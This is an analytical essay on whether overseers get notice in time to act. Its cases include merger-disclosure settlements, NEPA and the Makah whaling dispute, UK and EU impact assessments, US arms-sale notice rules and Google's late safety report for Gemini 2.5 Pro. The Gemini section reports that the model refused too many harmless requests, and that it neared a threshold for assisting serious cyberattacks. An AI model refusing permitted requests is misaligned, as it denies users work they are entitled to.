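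Fisch, Griffith and Solomon (2015), in *Confronting the Peppercorn Settlement in Merger Litigation*, tested whether shareholders gained anything from disclosure-only settlements. They argued that a company already has reason to publish good news about its deal, so a disclosure forced out by a lawsuit should be bad news and should reduce shareholder support. They studied 453 mergers worth at least $100 million each, announced from 2005 and completed by the end of 2012. They compared votes on deals that had disclosure-only settlements with votes on other deals, adjusting for influences such as the price offered.

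The study found that disclosure-only settlements had no significant effect on any of three measures of support for a deal. When support was measured as a share of votes cast, the estimated effect was zero to three decimal places. The median deal with a disclosure-only settlement won 99.1% of votes cast, compared with 99.0% for the median deal overall.

Shareholders gave less support to deals opposed by Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), a firm that advises large investors how to vote. Median support for those deals was 80.9%. After adjustment, a favourable recommendation was associated with 11 to 16 percentage points more support. ISS opposed only 17 deals, and it may have either persuaded investors or anticipated their views. If it persuaded them, many shareholders were relying on an expert to read the documents for them. Local radio may have played a similar role for voters in Brazil.

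The study has a serious gap because it includes only completed mergers. It omits any deal that collapsed after an embarrassing disclosure, as well as several hundred completed deals for which the researchers had no usable voting figures. Shareholders also vote only once, so nobody could compare their views before and after a disclosure.

The content of the disclosures probably matters more. Lawyers earned fees for extracting any disclosure, however minor, and many settlements added only details such as the discount rates behind a valuation. Fisch and colleagues thought it implausible that most large deals, prepared by leading lawyers and bankers, had left out anything important. Their result is therefore strong evidence that trivial information has no effect even when it arrives in time, but weak evidence about important information. A safety report padded with minor detail could fail in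 the same way.

Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears many of these cases, made such suits much less attractive with its 2016 *Trulia* decision. Cain, Fisch and colleagues found in *Mootness Fees* that lawyers then moved their suits to federal courts, where plaintiffs dropped the vast majority of them.

### Three days to read a bill

Legislators can also lack time to read what they are voting on, and sometimes have no impact assessment to help them. In California, a practice called "gut and amend" let leaders take a bill that had already passed its committees, replace the text with something unrelated and call a vote within hours.

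Proposition 54, which voters approved in November 2016, amended California's constitution so that neither house of the legislature may pass a bill until its final text has been in print and online for 72 hours. The only exception is for emergencies, when the governor must state in writing that the bill cannot wait and two-thirds of the house must agree.

The rule still allows gut-and-amend bills, in which leaders replace a bill's whole text, even in the last week of a session, if they publish the new version three days before the vote. In 2017 the Assembly also passed bills without waiting three days when they still had to go to the Senate, reasoning that the rule covered only the final vote. The measure's sponsors disagreed.

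Three days is long enough for a lobbyist or reporter to read most bills and contact legislators, but usually too short to hold new hearings. The rule's effect on legislation is hard to measure because leaders may soften or abandon a proposal before publishing it, which leaves no vote on the original version to study.

The waiting period also makes late corrections harder, since any amendment restarts the 72 hours. If someone finds a mistake two days before the session ends, legislators don't have time to fix it and must pass the bill with the mistake, reject it or wait for the next session.

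## Impact statements written after the choice was made

A legislator who has three days to read a bill can learn what the law would say, but not what it would cost or whom it would harm. To find out, governments write impact statements, also called impact assessments, which predict the effects of a proposed decision and compare it with alternatives. Officials write them for construction projects, new laws and, more recently, software that helps decide who gets a visa or a benefit.

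The body making the decision is the first reader of an impact statement. Officials who have to study the alternatives may find one they prefer, and outsiders can then check the officials' reasoning and object to it. Neither benefit is likely if the officials have already committed to a choice.

Suppose an agency can build a road along either of two routes that cost the same. It signs a contract for the northern route with a cancellation fee of $20 million, then commissions an impact statement. The statement's authors estimate that the southern route would do $15 million less environmental damage. Before the contract, the southern route was the better choice by $15 million. Now switching would lose $5 million, so even an agency that weighs both figures fairly will keep the northern route. The authors also know that their employer has already committed to that route, which may bias their estimates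 in its favor.

The US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1970 was the model for many later rules. A federal agency must write an environmental impact statement before it builds, funds or approves a project that would significantly affect the environment. If the agency is unsure whether the effects would be significant, it first writes a shorter environmental assessment, which leads either to a full statement or to a "finding of no significant impact". NEPA does not require the agency to choose the least harmful option.

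### The Makah whaling agreement

In a dispute over whale hunting, a US court had to decide when an agency had committed itself. The Makah, a tribe on the coast of Washington State, have a right to hunt whales under an 1855 treaty. They stopped in the 1920s, after commercial hunters had nearly wiped out the gray whale. In 1994 the US government took the eastern Pacific population off its endangered list, and the Makah then wanted to resume hunting. They asked the government to request a quota from the International Whaling Commission. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), part of the Commerce Department, agreed to help. The dates below come from the court's opinion and NOAA Fisheries' *Makah Tribal Whale Hunt Chronology*.

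| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 May 1995 | The tribe asks for help in obtaining a quota |
| 22 March 1996 | NOAA signs an agreement to request one |
| June 1996 | The United States makes the request, then withdraws it for lack of votes |
| 22 August 1997 | NOAA releases a draft environmental assessment, after a lawyer for two campaign groups complains |
| 13 October 1997 | NOAA signs a second agreement with the tribe |
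| 17 October 1997 | NOAA issues the final assessment and finds no significant impact; opponents sue |
| 18 October 1997 | The Commission approves the quota |
| 17 May 1999 | Makah hunters kill one whale |
| 9 June 2000 | The appeals court rules against the government |

Opponents knew about the plan early. The United States told the Commission of the tribe's interest in May 1995, and a House of Representatives committee voted unanimously against the proposal in June 1996. But NOAA did not give opponents an environmental assessment until 17 months after its agreement became binding.

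In *Metcalf v. Daley* (2000), Judge Stephen Trott wrote for two of the three appeals judges. Earlier cases required agencies to finish their environmental review before any "irreversible and irretrievable commitment of resources". Trott found that NOAA had made that commitment in March 1996. If NOAA had later found significant environmental effects, it might have had to break its contract with the tribe. NOAA could have made its promise conditional on the review but did not.

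The judges also thought the commitment had probably influenced the assessment. NOAA described the decision as whether to support the tribe, although it had promised that support the year before. It also warned that any sign of withdrawal would probably cause a difficult dispute with the Makah. Trott compared the case to an earlier one in which the Forest Service had planned to build a logging road first and study the logging afterwards, by which time the road would have made the argument for cutting the timber much stronger.

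Judge Andrew Kleinfeld accepted the legal test but disagreed about when the decision was made. The 1996 agreement did not allow anyone to kill a whale, because the Commission still had to approve a quota and NOAA still had to issue regulations. The Commission seemed likely to refuse, so an early review might have wasted about 200 pages of expensive work. Kleinfeld also objected that his colleagues had rejected the assessment without finding a mistake in it. He argued that officials always know which answer they want, and that punishing them for writing it down will only teach them to hide it.

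Kleinfeld was right that NOAA could still legally withdraw. But the decision was already hard to reverse, because withdrawing would have meant breaking a written promise to a tribe with treaty rights. A conditional promise would have addressed much of both judges' concern, since NOAA could have tested the Commission's view while remaining free to withdraw.

The court ordered the agencies to cancel the finding of no significant impact, suspend the agreement and write a new assessment. Judge Trott considered requiring a full impact statement, because officials who had already made their decision might make the same one again. He decided instead that the government would have to prove it had been objective if the new assessment came back to court.

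When NOAA began the new assessment, it said it aimed to accommodate the tribe's whaling rights "to the fullest extent possible". Thirteen months after the ruling, it again chose to allow five whales a year. The draft had favoured hunting only migrating whales, but the final version also allowed limited hunting of whales that feed along the coast in summer. The order on timing therefore led to a delay and a somewhat more permissive plan.

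The next lawsuit, *Anderson v. Evans*, had a much larger effect. In December 2002, the same appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, required a full impact statement and held that the tribe also needed a waiver from the Marine Mammal Protection Act, which generally forbids killing whales. The tribe requested the waiver in 2005 and received it in June 2024, according to NOAA Fisheries. It still needed a permit, and NOAA opened its application for public comment in March 2025. The Act's ban on killing whales contributed more to the long halt than the impact statement requirement did.

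### What US courts can do now

Trott relied on regulations from the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, that told agencies to start their reviews "at the earliest possible time". In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 1977 order on which the council had based its power to issue binding rules, and the council withdrew the regulations in an interim rule the next month. The council's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the withdrawal final on 8 January 2026.

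Agencies now follow their own procedures. The council also offers guidance, which the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *CEQ Released New Guidance on NEPA Reviews* (2026) describes as non-binding. NEPA still requires reviews of "proposed" actions, so opponents can argue that a review came too late, but they can no longer cite the clearest government-wide rule.

The council itself consulted the public late, inviting comments only when it published the interim rule. The rule took effect 15 days after the comment period closed. The council received about 108,385 submissions, including about 457 unique comments, and made no changes to the rule. It maintained that the law did not require it to consult. It also maintained that it lacked the authority to bind other agencies without the 1977 order, which would mean that no comment could have saved the regulations.

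The Supreme Court's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025) also made approvals harder to overturn. A federal board had written a 3,600-page impact statement before approving an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of Utah. A lower court cancelled the approval because the board had not fully studied the extra drilling and refining that the railway might cause. The justices reversed that ruling and told courts to defer to agencies on what a statement should cover. They added that a court need not cancel an approval over a flawed statement unless it has reason to believe the agency might have refused the project after writing a better one.

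The railway board had finished its statement before deciding, so the justices did not rule on late statements. But their test could be especially hard to meet when an agency commits itself early, because the commitment is evidence that it would have gone ahead anyway. Lower courts are already applying the new deference. In a case about a Connecticut airport, the D.C. Circuit (2026) wrote that judges must respect an agency's reasonably explained choice to put other values above environmental harm.

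An agency can also finish an assessment in time but not publish it. On 31 July 2025 the White House announced a 90,000-square-foot ballroom on the site of its East Wing. The National Park Service assessed the plan in August and predicted permanent harm to the grounds, but found no "significant" impact, partly because staff would keep photographs and some materials from the old building. The agency selected the ballroom because the president's office had said that no other option met its needs.

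In *National Trust for Historic Preservation v. National Park Service*, Millett and Garcia (2026) note that the Park Service published neither the assessment nor the finding, although NEPA describes an assessment as a public document. Crews demolished the East Wing within three days in October. The National Trust, a preservation group chartered by Congress, sued in December, and the government then filed both documents in court.

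A district judge at first refused to halt the work, relying on the government's assurance that construction below ground would not lock in the ballroom's design. The judge warned the government to be prepared to take down anything that did. On 31 March 2026 the judge ordered a halt to construction above ground, but appeals kept the order largely on hold. Millett and Garcia upheld it in August because Congress had probably not authorised the building. They treated the assessment as the government's admission that the harm would be permanent, but did not base their finding that the project was probably unlawful on the failure to publish it.

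On 31 August the Supreme Court voted five to four to let construction continue (CBS News, *Supreme Court continues to allow construction of Trump's White House ballroom*). The justices thought the Trust probably had no right to sue, and they did not decide whether the project was legal (Jeyaretnam, 2026, *Supreme Court Hands Trump a Win in Ballroom Plans*). If the Park Service had published its assessment in August 2025, opponents would have had about two months to use it before the demolition, though they would still have needed someone with the power to stop the work.

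### Whether statements change projects or only delay them

It is hard to measure how often impact statements improve projects, because an agency that drops a bad plan early may never publish a statement about it. Serge Taylor's *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984) examined the Forest Service and the Army Corps of Engineers and found that the effect of requiring statements depended on environmental specialists inside an agency and critics outside it. The specialists could press for changes, and their colleagues had more reason to listen when outsiders might sue. If Taylor was right, courts that defer more to agencies will also weaken the specialists.

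The main objection to these reviews is that they take too long. In *Seven County*, the Supreme Court said that agencies afraid of lawsuits had spent more and more time on longer and longer statements, so fewer projects were finished and many cost more. The White House council reported in 2020 that agencies took an average of four and a half years to complete an impact statement and reach a decision. In 2023 Congress set limits of two years and 150 pages.

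Lawsuits add to the delay. The Utah board published its draft statement in October 2020 and approved the railway 14 months later. Construction had not begun by May 2025, 41 months after the approval. The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours faster permitting, studied appeals court cases from 2013 to 2022 in *Understanding NEPA Litigation* (2024). It found that agencies won about 80% of the cases, but that the cases ended an average of 4.2 years after the agency published its review.

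These figures are good evidence for shorter statements and faster courts, but weaker evidence against starting early, since an agency can study a project's effects while engineers are still designing it. Starting late saves work only on projects that would have failed for another reason, as Kleinfeld expected of the whaling proposal.

### British assessments that miss the vote

In Britain, departments write impact assessments for many new laws, including statutory instruments, which ministers make under powers Parliament has already given them. Parliament can usually only accept or reject an instrument, not amend it. An assessment can help members decide how to vote if they receive it in time.

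Alexandra Sinclair, writing for the Legal Action Group, found that departments repeatedly produced assessments late, or not at all, for instruments with a financial impact above £5 million. Late assessments often arrived after the committees examining the instruments had reported, by which point Sinclair considered them "effectively useless".

An assessment can also arrive just early enough to weaken an objection. In December 2021 ministers asked Parliament to extend compulsory Covid-19 vaccination to more health and care workers. One member of the House of Lords proposed refusing approval because the health department had not published a full assessment. The department submitted it on the Friday before the Tuesday debate, which left other members one working day to read it. The member who had objected found it online over the weekend. According to the House of Lords debate record, *Health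 and Social Care Act 2008 (Regulated Activities) (Amendment) (Coronavirus) (No. 2)* (2021), that member no longer expected to force a vote, though the department was still "seriously in breach of its obligations".

Ministers abandoned the requirement early in 2022, before it took full effect, citing the milder Omicron variant. The delay between approval and enforcement allowed them to change course, but there is little sign that the assessment persuaded them to.

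The Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee, a cross-party Lords committee that reviews hundreds of instruments a year, examined the wider problem in *Losing Impact* (2022). It accepted that Brexit and the pandemic had for a time forced departments to legislate quickly, but those emergencies had largely passed, according to UK Parliament's *Why the government's impact assessment system is failing Parliament and the public* (2022). It recommended that ministers present every assessment to Parliament at the same time as the instrument, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Peers say system of impact assessments for Government legislation is "failing Parliament"*.

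The report led to one modest change. In *RPC response to recommendation in Lords' committee report* (2022), the Regulatory Policy Committee, an independent body that checks the quality of assessments, promised to publish the opinions it had given departments as soon as the legislation reached Parliament. Members would see criticism of an assessment sooner, but departments would be under no new obligation to finish one.

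The government introduced the Illegal Migration Bill on 7 March 2023 to detain and remove people who arrived in the country without permission, mainly in small boats. The House of Commons passed it on 26 April, and the Home Office published its economic assessment 61 days later, on 26 June. Officials estimated that sending one person to a third country such as Rwanda would cost £169,000, and that deterring one arrival would save £106,000 in asylum support.

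Members of the Commons had therefore approved the bill without the government's own estimate of its costs. Parliament as a whole could still use the assessment, because the Lords could amend the bill and the Commons had to vote on their changes in July. The government made concessions on detaining children and pregnant women, but these answered humanitarian objections that members had raised without the cost figures. The main scheme survived, and the bill became law on 20 July. Like the House committee that opposed the Makah hunt, members already knew enough to disagree. An earlier estimate might have influenced a closer vote, but the government had a large majority and had made the bill a priority.

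### Urgent proposals in the European Union

In the European Union, the Commission proposes laws, and the European Parliament and the member governments amend and adopt them. An assessment published with the proposal therefore reaches legislators while they can still change almost everything. The Commission has agreed to assess initiatives it expects to have significant economic, environmental or social effects, but it may depart from its usual procedures in urgent cases.

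The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, examined three proposals that the Commission had treated as urgent, on companies' sustainability duties, farm policy and migrant smuggling. On 27 November 2025 she concluded that procedural failings in the three cases together amounted to maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudsman finds maladministration in how Commission prepared urgent legislative proposals*.

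Anjinho found that the Commission had not properly justified treating the sustainability proposal, Omnibus I, as urgent. The Commission's departments had less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on one another's concerns about the draft, according to MLex's *EU commission mishandled urgent sustainability simplification rules, Ombudswoman says* (2025). An ordinary consultation might have caught errors while the text was still private and easy to change.

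The Ombudsman can recommend better practice but cannot cancel a proposal. The Brussels Times' *Ombudsman accuses EU Commission of cutting corners in urgent law-making* reports that the Commission replied only in February 2026. By then, negotiators for Parliament and the member governments had agreed on the new sustainability rules. The finding could influence how the Commission prepares its next urgent proposal, but it came too late to improve the preparation of this one.

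Eight days before Anjinho announced her findings, the Commission had published another package without a full impact assessment. That package, the Digital Omnibus of 19 November 2025, included a proposal to amend the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The Act's duties on general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, but its rules for many "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed postponing those rules by up to 16 months, mainly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready.

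The Commission had invited evidence from 16 September to 14 October 2025. It published the proposal with a staff working document that described the problems and estimated savings for businesses. It argued that a full assessment was unnecessary because the changes were targeted and technical, and left no substantially different options to compare. That argument is stronger for minor corrections than for the postponement, because a shorter postponement was an obvious alternative. A fuller assessment could have compared the savings for companies with the disadvantage to people who would go without the protections for longer.

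Legislators received the proposal 256 days before the original rules were due to apply. They could amend it or commission their own research, so they had far more power than the Makah hunt's opponents. But if they failed to agree in time, companies would face the rules without the standards. The deadline made further study risky, although the Commission had known the date since the Act became law in 2024.

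### Canada's questionnaire for automated decisions

Canada's federal government requires a similar check before its departments use software to make, or help officials make, decisions about people and businesses. Under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which it began enforcing in 2020, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results before the system goes live. Government guidance tells departments to complete the assessment at the start of the design phase and again before launch.

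The assessment is a questionnaire about the system's purpose, data, design and likely effects. The answers produce a score that places the system at one of four levels, with stricter safeguards at higher levels. From level II, for example, the department must have experts review the system, and at levels III and IV a human must make the final decision. A department that completes the questionnaire early can still redesign the system to lower its risk.

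Outsiders may get much less notice. The directive sets no waiting period between publication and launch, so a department can comply by publishing the day before it switches a system on. The answers also don't need approval from an independent regulator.

The published record suggests that many systems have no public assessment. In April 2024, the researcher Joanna Redden and colleagues released a register of about 300 automated tools that Canadian public bodies, mostly federal ones, had used or tested. The federal government had then published fewer than 20 Algorithmic Impact Assessments. The gap overstates non-compliance, since some of the tools predated the directive and others, such as research software, did not help to make decisions about anyone. It also doesn't show how many departments completed an assessment on time but published it late. To measure that, researchers would need each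 system's launch date and assessment date.

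## Advance notice without a veto: US arms sales

Canada's directive sets no waiting period, but the US Arms Export Control Act does. The president must tell Congress about a major arms sale 15 or 30 days before completing it, and by custom the State Department tells two committees weeks earlier. Congress therefore usually hears in time, but it can block a sale only by passing a law, which the president can veto.

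### How Congress reviews a sale

The Act covers both the US government's sales to other governments and commercial exports that need a licence. For most buyers, the notice rules apply to major defence equipment worth at least $14 million and to other defence articles or services worth at least $50 million. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026) sets out the steps.

The State Department first sends a confidential notice to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee. This practice began with a promise in a 1976 letter from the Defense Department. Since 2012, the committees have received the confidential notice 20 to 40 days before the formal one. The chair of either committee, or its senior member from the minority party, can place a "hold" on the sale. The department generally does not send the formal notice while a hold is in place, but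 no law prevents it from doing so.

The formal notice starts the waiting period, which is 15 calendar days for NATO members, Japan, Australia, South Korea, Israel and New Zealand, and 30 days for everyone else. During that time Congress can pass a joint resolution of disapproval. If the Senate committee has not acted within ten days, any senator who supports the resolution can ask the full Senate to take it up. The House has no such procedure under the Act, so its committee can block a resolution by not acting on it.

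If Congress has not blocked the sale by the end of the period, the government may offer the contract or issue the licence. *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (Trout, 2026) lists such "report-and-wait" requirements among the tools Congress can write into law.

The waiting period also has to be longer than the overseer's own procedures take. Suppose a senator introduces a resolution on the day of a 30-day notice, just before a three-week recess. The waiting period keeps running during the recess, but the committee's ten days may not. Supporters might then be unable to force a vote until day 31.

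### How Congress lost its veto

Congress once had more power over arms sales. A 1974 amendment let it block a sale by concurrent resolution, which needs a simple majority in each chamber and does not go to the president.

In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a provision of immigration law that let one chamber of Congress overturn an executive decision to allow someone to stay in the country. The Court held that an act of Congress with legal force must pass both chambers and go to the president. Arms sales law had the same defect, because it let Congress block a sale by concurrent resolution, which passes both chambers but does not go to the president. In 1986 Congress replaced the concurrent resolution with a joint resolution, which the president can sign or veto.

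With every member voting, 218 representatives and 51 senators could once stop an arms sale. Opponents now need 290 representatives and 67 senators to override a veto, so a president can save any sale with the support of 34 senators.

In 1986, President Reagan proposed selling Saudi Arabia 1,700 Sidewinder missiles, 100 Harpoon missiles and a supply of portable Stinger anti-aircraft missiles. The Senate voted 73 to 22 to block the sale, and the House voted 356 to 62. Reagan vetoed the resolution but dropped the Stingers from the sale, and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding him. Under the old rule, which did not allow a presidential veto, Congress would have stopped the whole sale.

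### What happened to contested sales

The Congressional Research Service's *Fact Sheet* (2022) counts 274 resolutions against arms sales from 1974 to May 2022, 172 concurrent and 102 joint. Only one joint resolution became law, and it led Reagan to postpone a sale to Jordan. Congress has never permanently blocked a sale this way, but it has affected several.

| Year | Proposed sale | What Congress did | Outcome |
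|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | Radar aircraft and other equipment for Saudi Arabia | The House voted against it, 301 to 111; the Senate let it proceed, 52 to 48 | Reagan made written commitments and the sale went ahead |
| 1985 | Arms for Jordan | Passed a joint resolution that became law | Reagan postponed the sale |
| 1986 | Missiles for Saudi Arabia | Voted to block it, but could not override the veto | The sale went ahead without Stingers |
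| 2016 | Eight F-16 fighters for Pakistan | Members objected to US funding; an attempt to block the sale failed | Pakistan did not accept in time and the offer expired |
| 2019 | 22 transfers to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan | Voted to block three, but could not override the vetoes | The government proceeded with the sales |

The 1981 sale is weak evidence for the value of notice alone, because Reagan's commitments came from bargaining with a Congress that could still block sales by simple majority. In 1985 Congress wrote those commitments into law, requiring the president to certify before delivery that they had been met. In the Pakistani case, members of Congress had power over the money, and once they objected to a US subsidy for the aircraft, the State Department told Pakistan to use its own funds.

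These disputes all became public, but the effect of the earlier, confidential stage is harder to document. The clearest evidence is of delay. The State Department Inspector General's *Review of the Department of State's Role in Arms Transfers* (2020) found that members of Congress had placed holds on 15 of the 22 transfers in the 2019 group. Six of those holds had lasted more than a year, over 12 times the legal waiting period. Members allowed Saudi Arabia and the Emirates to buy air and missile defences but held up guided bombs that the two countries might use in Yemen.

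The Congressional Research Service thinks consultations may also have dissuaded presidents from formally proposing some sales. Outsiders can't count those cases, just as they can't count the projects that agencies drop before publishing an impact statement.

### Emergencies that end the wait

The president can skip the waiting period by notifying Congress that an emergency requires an immediate sale. The notice must describe the emergency in detail, but the Act does not define "emergency," and the president does not need Congress to agree that one exists. The exception has a reasonable purpose. The Biden administration used it to send ammunition to Ukraine in April 2022, two months after Russia's full-scale invasion.

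In May 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared an emergency for the 22 transfers in the table, worth about $8.1 billion, citing threats from Iran. The State Department Office of Inspector General found that the declaration met the requirements of the Arms Export Control Act, but it did not assess whether there was an emergency. It also found that the department had not fully assessed the risk that the guided bombs would kill civilians.

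CNN's *State Dept watchdog finds Saudi arms sale was legal* (2020), based on an unredacted copy of the watchdog's report, reports that staff first proposed an emergency declaration on 3 April, after Pompeo asked how the department could proceed with the sales. The public version left out that date. If the department had formally notified Congress that day, the 30 days would have ended on 3 May, 20 days before Pompeo signed the declaration. Officials told the inspector general that threats related to Iran had increased by the time of the decision. That may explain why Pompeo acted in late May, but the department had already had time to follow the ordinary procedure.

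Congress learned of the declaration on 24 May. The Senate passed resolutions against all 22 transfers on 20 June, and the House passed three of those resolutions on 17 July. President Trump vetoed the three a week later, and on 29 July the Senate failed to override the vetoes. The House had taken 54 days to act, so at that pace it would have missed the ordinary deadline too.

Congress can pass a law to stop or change a sale at any time until delivery, although cancelling a signed contract may damage relations with the buyer and cost the US government money. Most of the weapons had still not arrived when the inspector general's staff examined the sales in late 2019. The buyers had received everything in only four of the 22 cases, and only $20 million of the $3.9 billion in government-to-government sales had begun.

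Those figures weaken the argument that the sales could not wait 30 days. The department replied that the most critical commercial deliveries had followed almost immediately. The figures also show that Congress had months to act after the declaration, but it failed because it lacked the votes to override a veto. The department removed both figures from the public report, which appeared more than 14 months after the declaration.

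Emergency declarations have since become more common. The Biden administration used them for Israel in 2023 and for Ukraine again in 2024. Secretary of State Marco Rubio declared emergencies for bomb sales to Israel in February 2025 and March 2026, and for sales to the Emirates, Jordan and Kuwait on 19 March 2026. Legis1, a political information service, reports more declarations in May 2026 for Israel, the Emirates, Kuwait and Qatar. A declaration speeds up a sale to Israel by at most 15 days.

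### Bargaining power or formality

*Eroding What's Left of Congressional Arms Transfer Oversight*, from the Stimson Center, a Washington research group, describes holds as one of the few practical ways Congress can influence arms sales. Members can ask for changes in private, and the administration can make them without a public dispute that embarrasses the buyer. The administration also needs members' cooperation on other matters, so it has a reason to respect holds even though it could legally ignore them.

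The 2019 declaration partly supports this view. The holds were more than a formality, since they delayed the sales for over a year. But the holds lasted only as long as the administration preferred waiting to a fight with Congress.

The custom has since weakened. According to the Stimson Center, the Trump administration bypassed holds twice in the first months of its second term, on arms for Israel and for the Emirates. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had placed the hold on arms for the Emirates. Critics accuse the Emirates of arming a paramilitary group in Sudan's civil war.

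On 16 September 2026 Meeks announced another hold, on $2.8 billion of bombs for Israel, a day after the State Department gave informal notice. ABC News' *Top Democrat places hold on Trump administration’s plan to sell heavy bombs* (2026), an Associated Press story, described the hold as unlikely to affect the sale because Rubio could declare an emergency. A hold that an administration can bypass so easily gives members little bargaining power.

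Advance notice probably achieves more than the public record shows, because sales reach a vote only when private bargaining has failed. Even so, the documented successes are mostly delays and partial concessions. Early notice seems to help most when a president can give up part of a sale, as Reagan did with the Stingers, or has no urgent need to complete it. It has done little against an administration determined to go ahead.

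### Features that matter in other notice rules

Any rule that gives an overseer notice but no power to block can have the same weaknesses, so the 30-day US window for frontier models may have them too. A longer wait helps an overseer that needs more time to study a decision or organise opposition, but it would have made little difference in 2019, when members of Congress knew what they opposed and had already delayed some sales for a year.

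To influence a decision, an overseer without a veto needs something else the decision-maker wants, such as money, cooperation or public approval. Confidential notice makes public approval harder to use as leverage, but it can make compromise easier because neither side has yet taken a public position.

Emergency exceptions are hard to avoid, because some decisions are urgent and the decision-maker often knows this first. But an exception is likely to become routine if the decision-maker alone judges the emergency and faces no consequences for being wrong. A stricter rule could limit the exception to items ready for immediate delivery, which would have excluded many of the 2019 transfers, or it could cancel the approval after a set time unless the overseer confirms it.

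Thresholds can leave important decisions outside the rule. The State Department Office of Inspector General found that from January 2017 until its review in late 2019, the department approved 4,221 transfers to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates that were too small to require notice. They were worth $11.2 billion in total, an average of about $2.7 million each. Some included parts for guided bombs, although members of Congress had placed holds on larger sales of similar items.

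A decision can also change after the overseer has examined it. For ten years after a notice, the Act requires the president to report any upgrade to the equipment's technology or capability at least 45 days before delivery. A large enough upgrade requires a new notice and waiting period.

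## Gemini 2.5 Pro: a safety document three weeks after release

When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, no US law set a deadline for AI developers to publish safety reports. Google had promised governments that it would test its most capable models before deploying them and report on them publicly, but it had not said when it would publish the reports. It published the first model card 22 days after the release, and the results of its tests for dangerous capabilities 12 days after that.

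### From the release to the lawmakers' letter

Most of the dates below come from *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI. The rest come from press reports.

| Date in 2025 | Days after release | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 0 | Google releases the model as "experimental", without a model card |
| 2 April | 8 | A spokesperson says that testing came before release and that a report is on its way |
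| 3 April | 9 | Google's head of product for Gemini says the model has no card because it is experimental |
| 16 April | 22 | Google publishes a short model card |
| 28 April | 34 | Google adds dangerous-capability results and mentions outside testers without naming them |
| 29 August | 157 | 60 UK lawmakers accuse Google of breaking its commitments |

Google gave two different explanations in early April. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, quote a spokesperson as saying that Google had finished its "pre-release testing" and that documents were "forthcoming". The spokesperson did not answer questions about whether UK AISI or its US counterpart had tested the model. Tulsee Doshi, the head of product, said, according to TIME, that Google releases an experimental model in a limited way, collects feedback and improves the model, then publishes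 a card when the finished product launches.

But Google had already offered Gemini 2.5 Pro to all of its hundreds of millions of free users, so this release was not limited. As the model's host, Google could still withdraw it or tighten the safeguards, but withdrawal would have disrupted those users. Within nine days, the decision had therefore become harder to reverse, and outsiders still had no safety document to read.

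### What the model cards contained

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), published on 16 April, was about six pages long. It compared the model with an older one, Gemini 1.5 Pro, on five automated tests. In one, the new model's rate of breaking Google's content rules in text was 3.6 percentage points lower. Google listed the main safety limitations as refusing too many harmless requests and sometimes sounding "preachy". Google said it had also tested for dangerous capabilities before release, but it gave no results and promised a separate report soon.

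Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager". He suspected that Google either had not finished its safety tests or was holding back results until the full launch. Google replied that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*).

The longer 9 May version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) covers weapons, hacking, AI research and deception. Google found that the model did not reach any of its "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without safeguards, but it did pass an early-warning threshold for helping people carry out serious cyberattacks. On a new set of hacking challenges, it solved 11 of 28 at the level of a graduate student and 4 of 12 at the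 level of an experienced professional. Google thought a revised model might reach the critical level within months, so it planned to test more often and speed up its work on safeguards.

It is unclear when Google ran these tests. In the first card, Google listed them among evaluations held "prior to release". The May version drops those words and adds that tests of the previous model, Gemini 2.0, had made Google confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach the critical levels. The change may be ordinary editing. But if Google had the hacking results by 25 March, it could have published them that day. If it did not, it would have had to delay the model for readers to have the results at release.

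### What Google had promised about timing

Google and several other companies accepted voluntary commitments at the White House in July 2023. *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023) records their agreement to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases" that were more powerful overall than the existing industry frontier. The reports were to include safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The commitment had no deadline, but the document's introduction describes publishing test results as part of making products safe "before introducing them to the public", which implies publication by launch but does not clearly require it.

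In May 2024, Google and 15 other organisations made further commitments at a summit in Seoul. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), required them to assess a model's risks at several stages, including "before deploying that model or system". They also agreed to be open about how they did this and to explain how outsiders such as governments were involved, "if at all". The text set a deadline for assessing risks but none for publicly reporting on the assessment.

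The "experimental" label was a weak defence, because neither text made an exception for experimental models. The White House commitment covered "public releases", and Google's own announcement described Gemini 2.5 Pro as state of the art, as the newsletter Transformer pointed out within days. The Seoul text did not define deployment, but a model that anyone can use is deployed in the ordinary sense of the word.

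The lack of a deadline was a better defense, since a report published after 22 days has still been published. But most people would take a promise to report on a release to mean reporting while the information was still useful. If Google wanted a month's grace, it could have said so when it signed. The late model card violated the purpose of the commitments more clearly than their wording. Google's silence about outside testers was harder to defend, because the Seoul commitments specifically covered that information.

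### What an earlier card could have changed

The lawmakers sent their letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which now lists 63 signatories, asked the company to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed and to publish a timetable for future safety reports. It also asked Google to disclose which outside testers examined each model and when.

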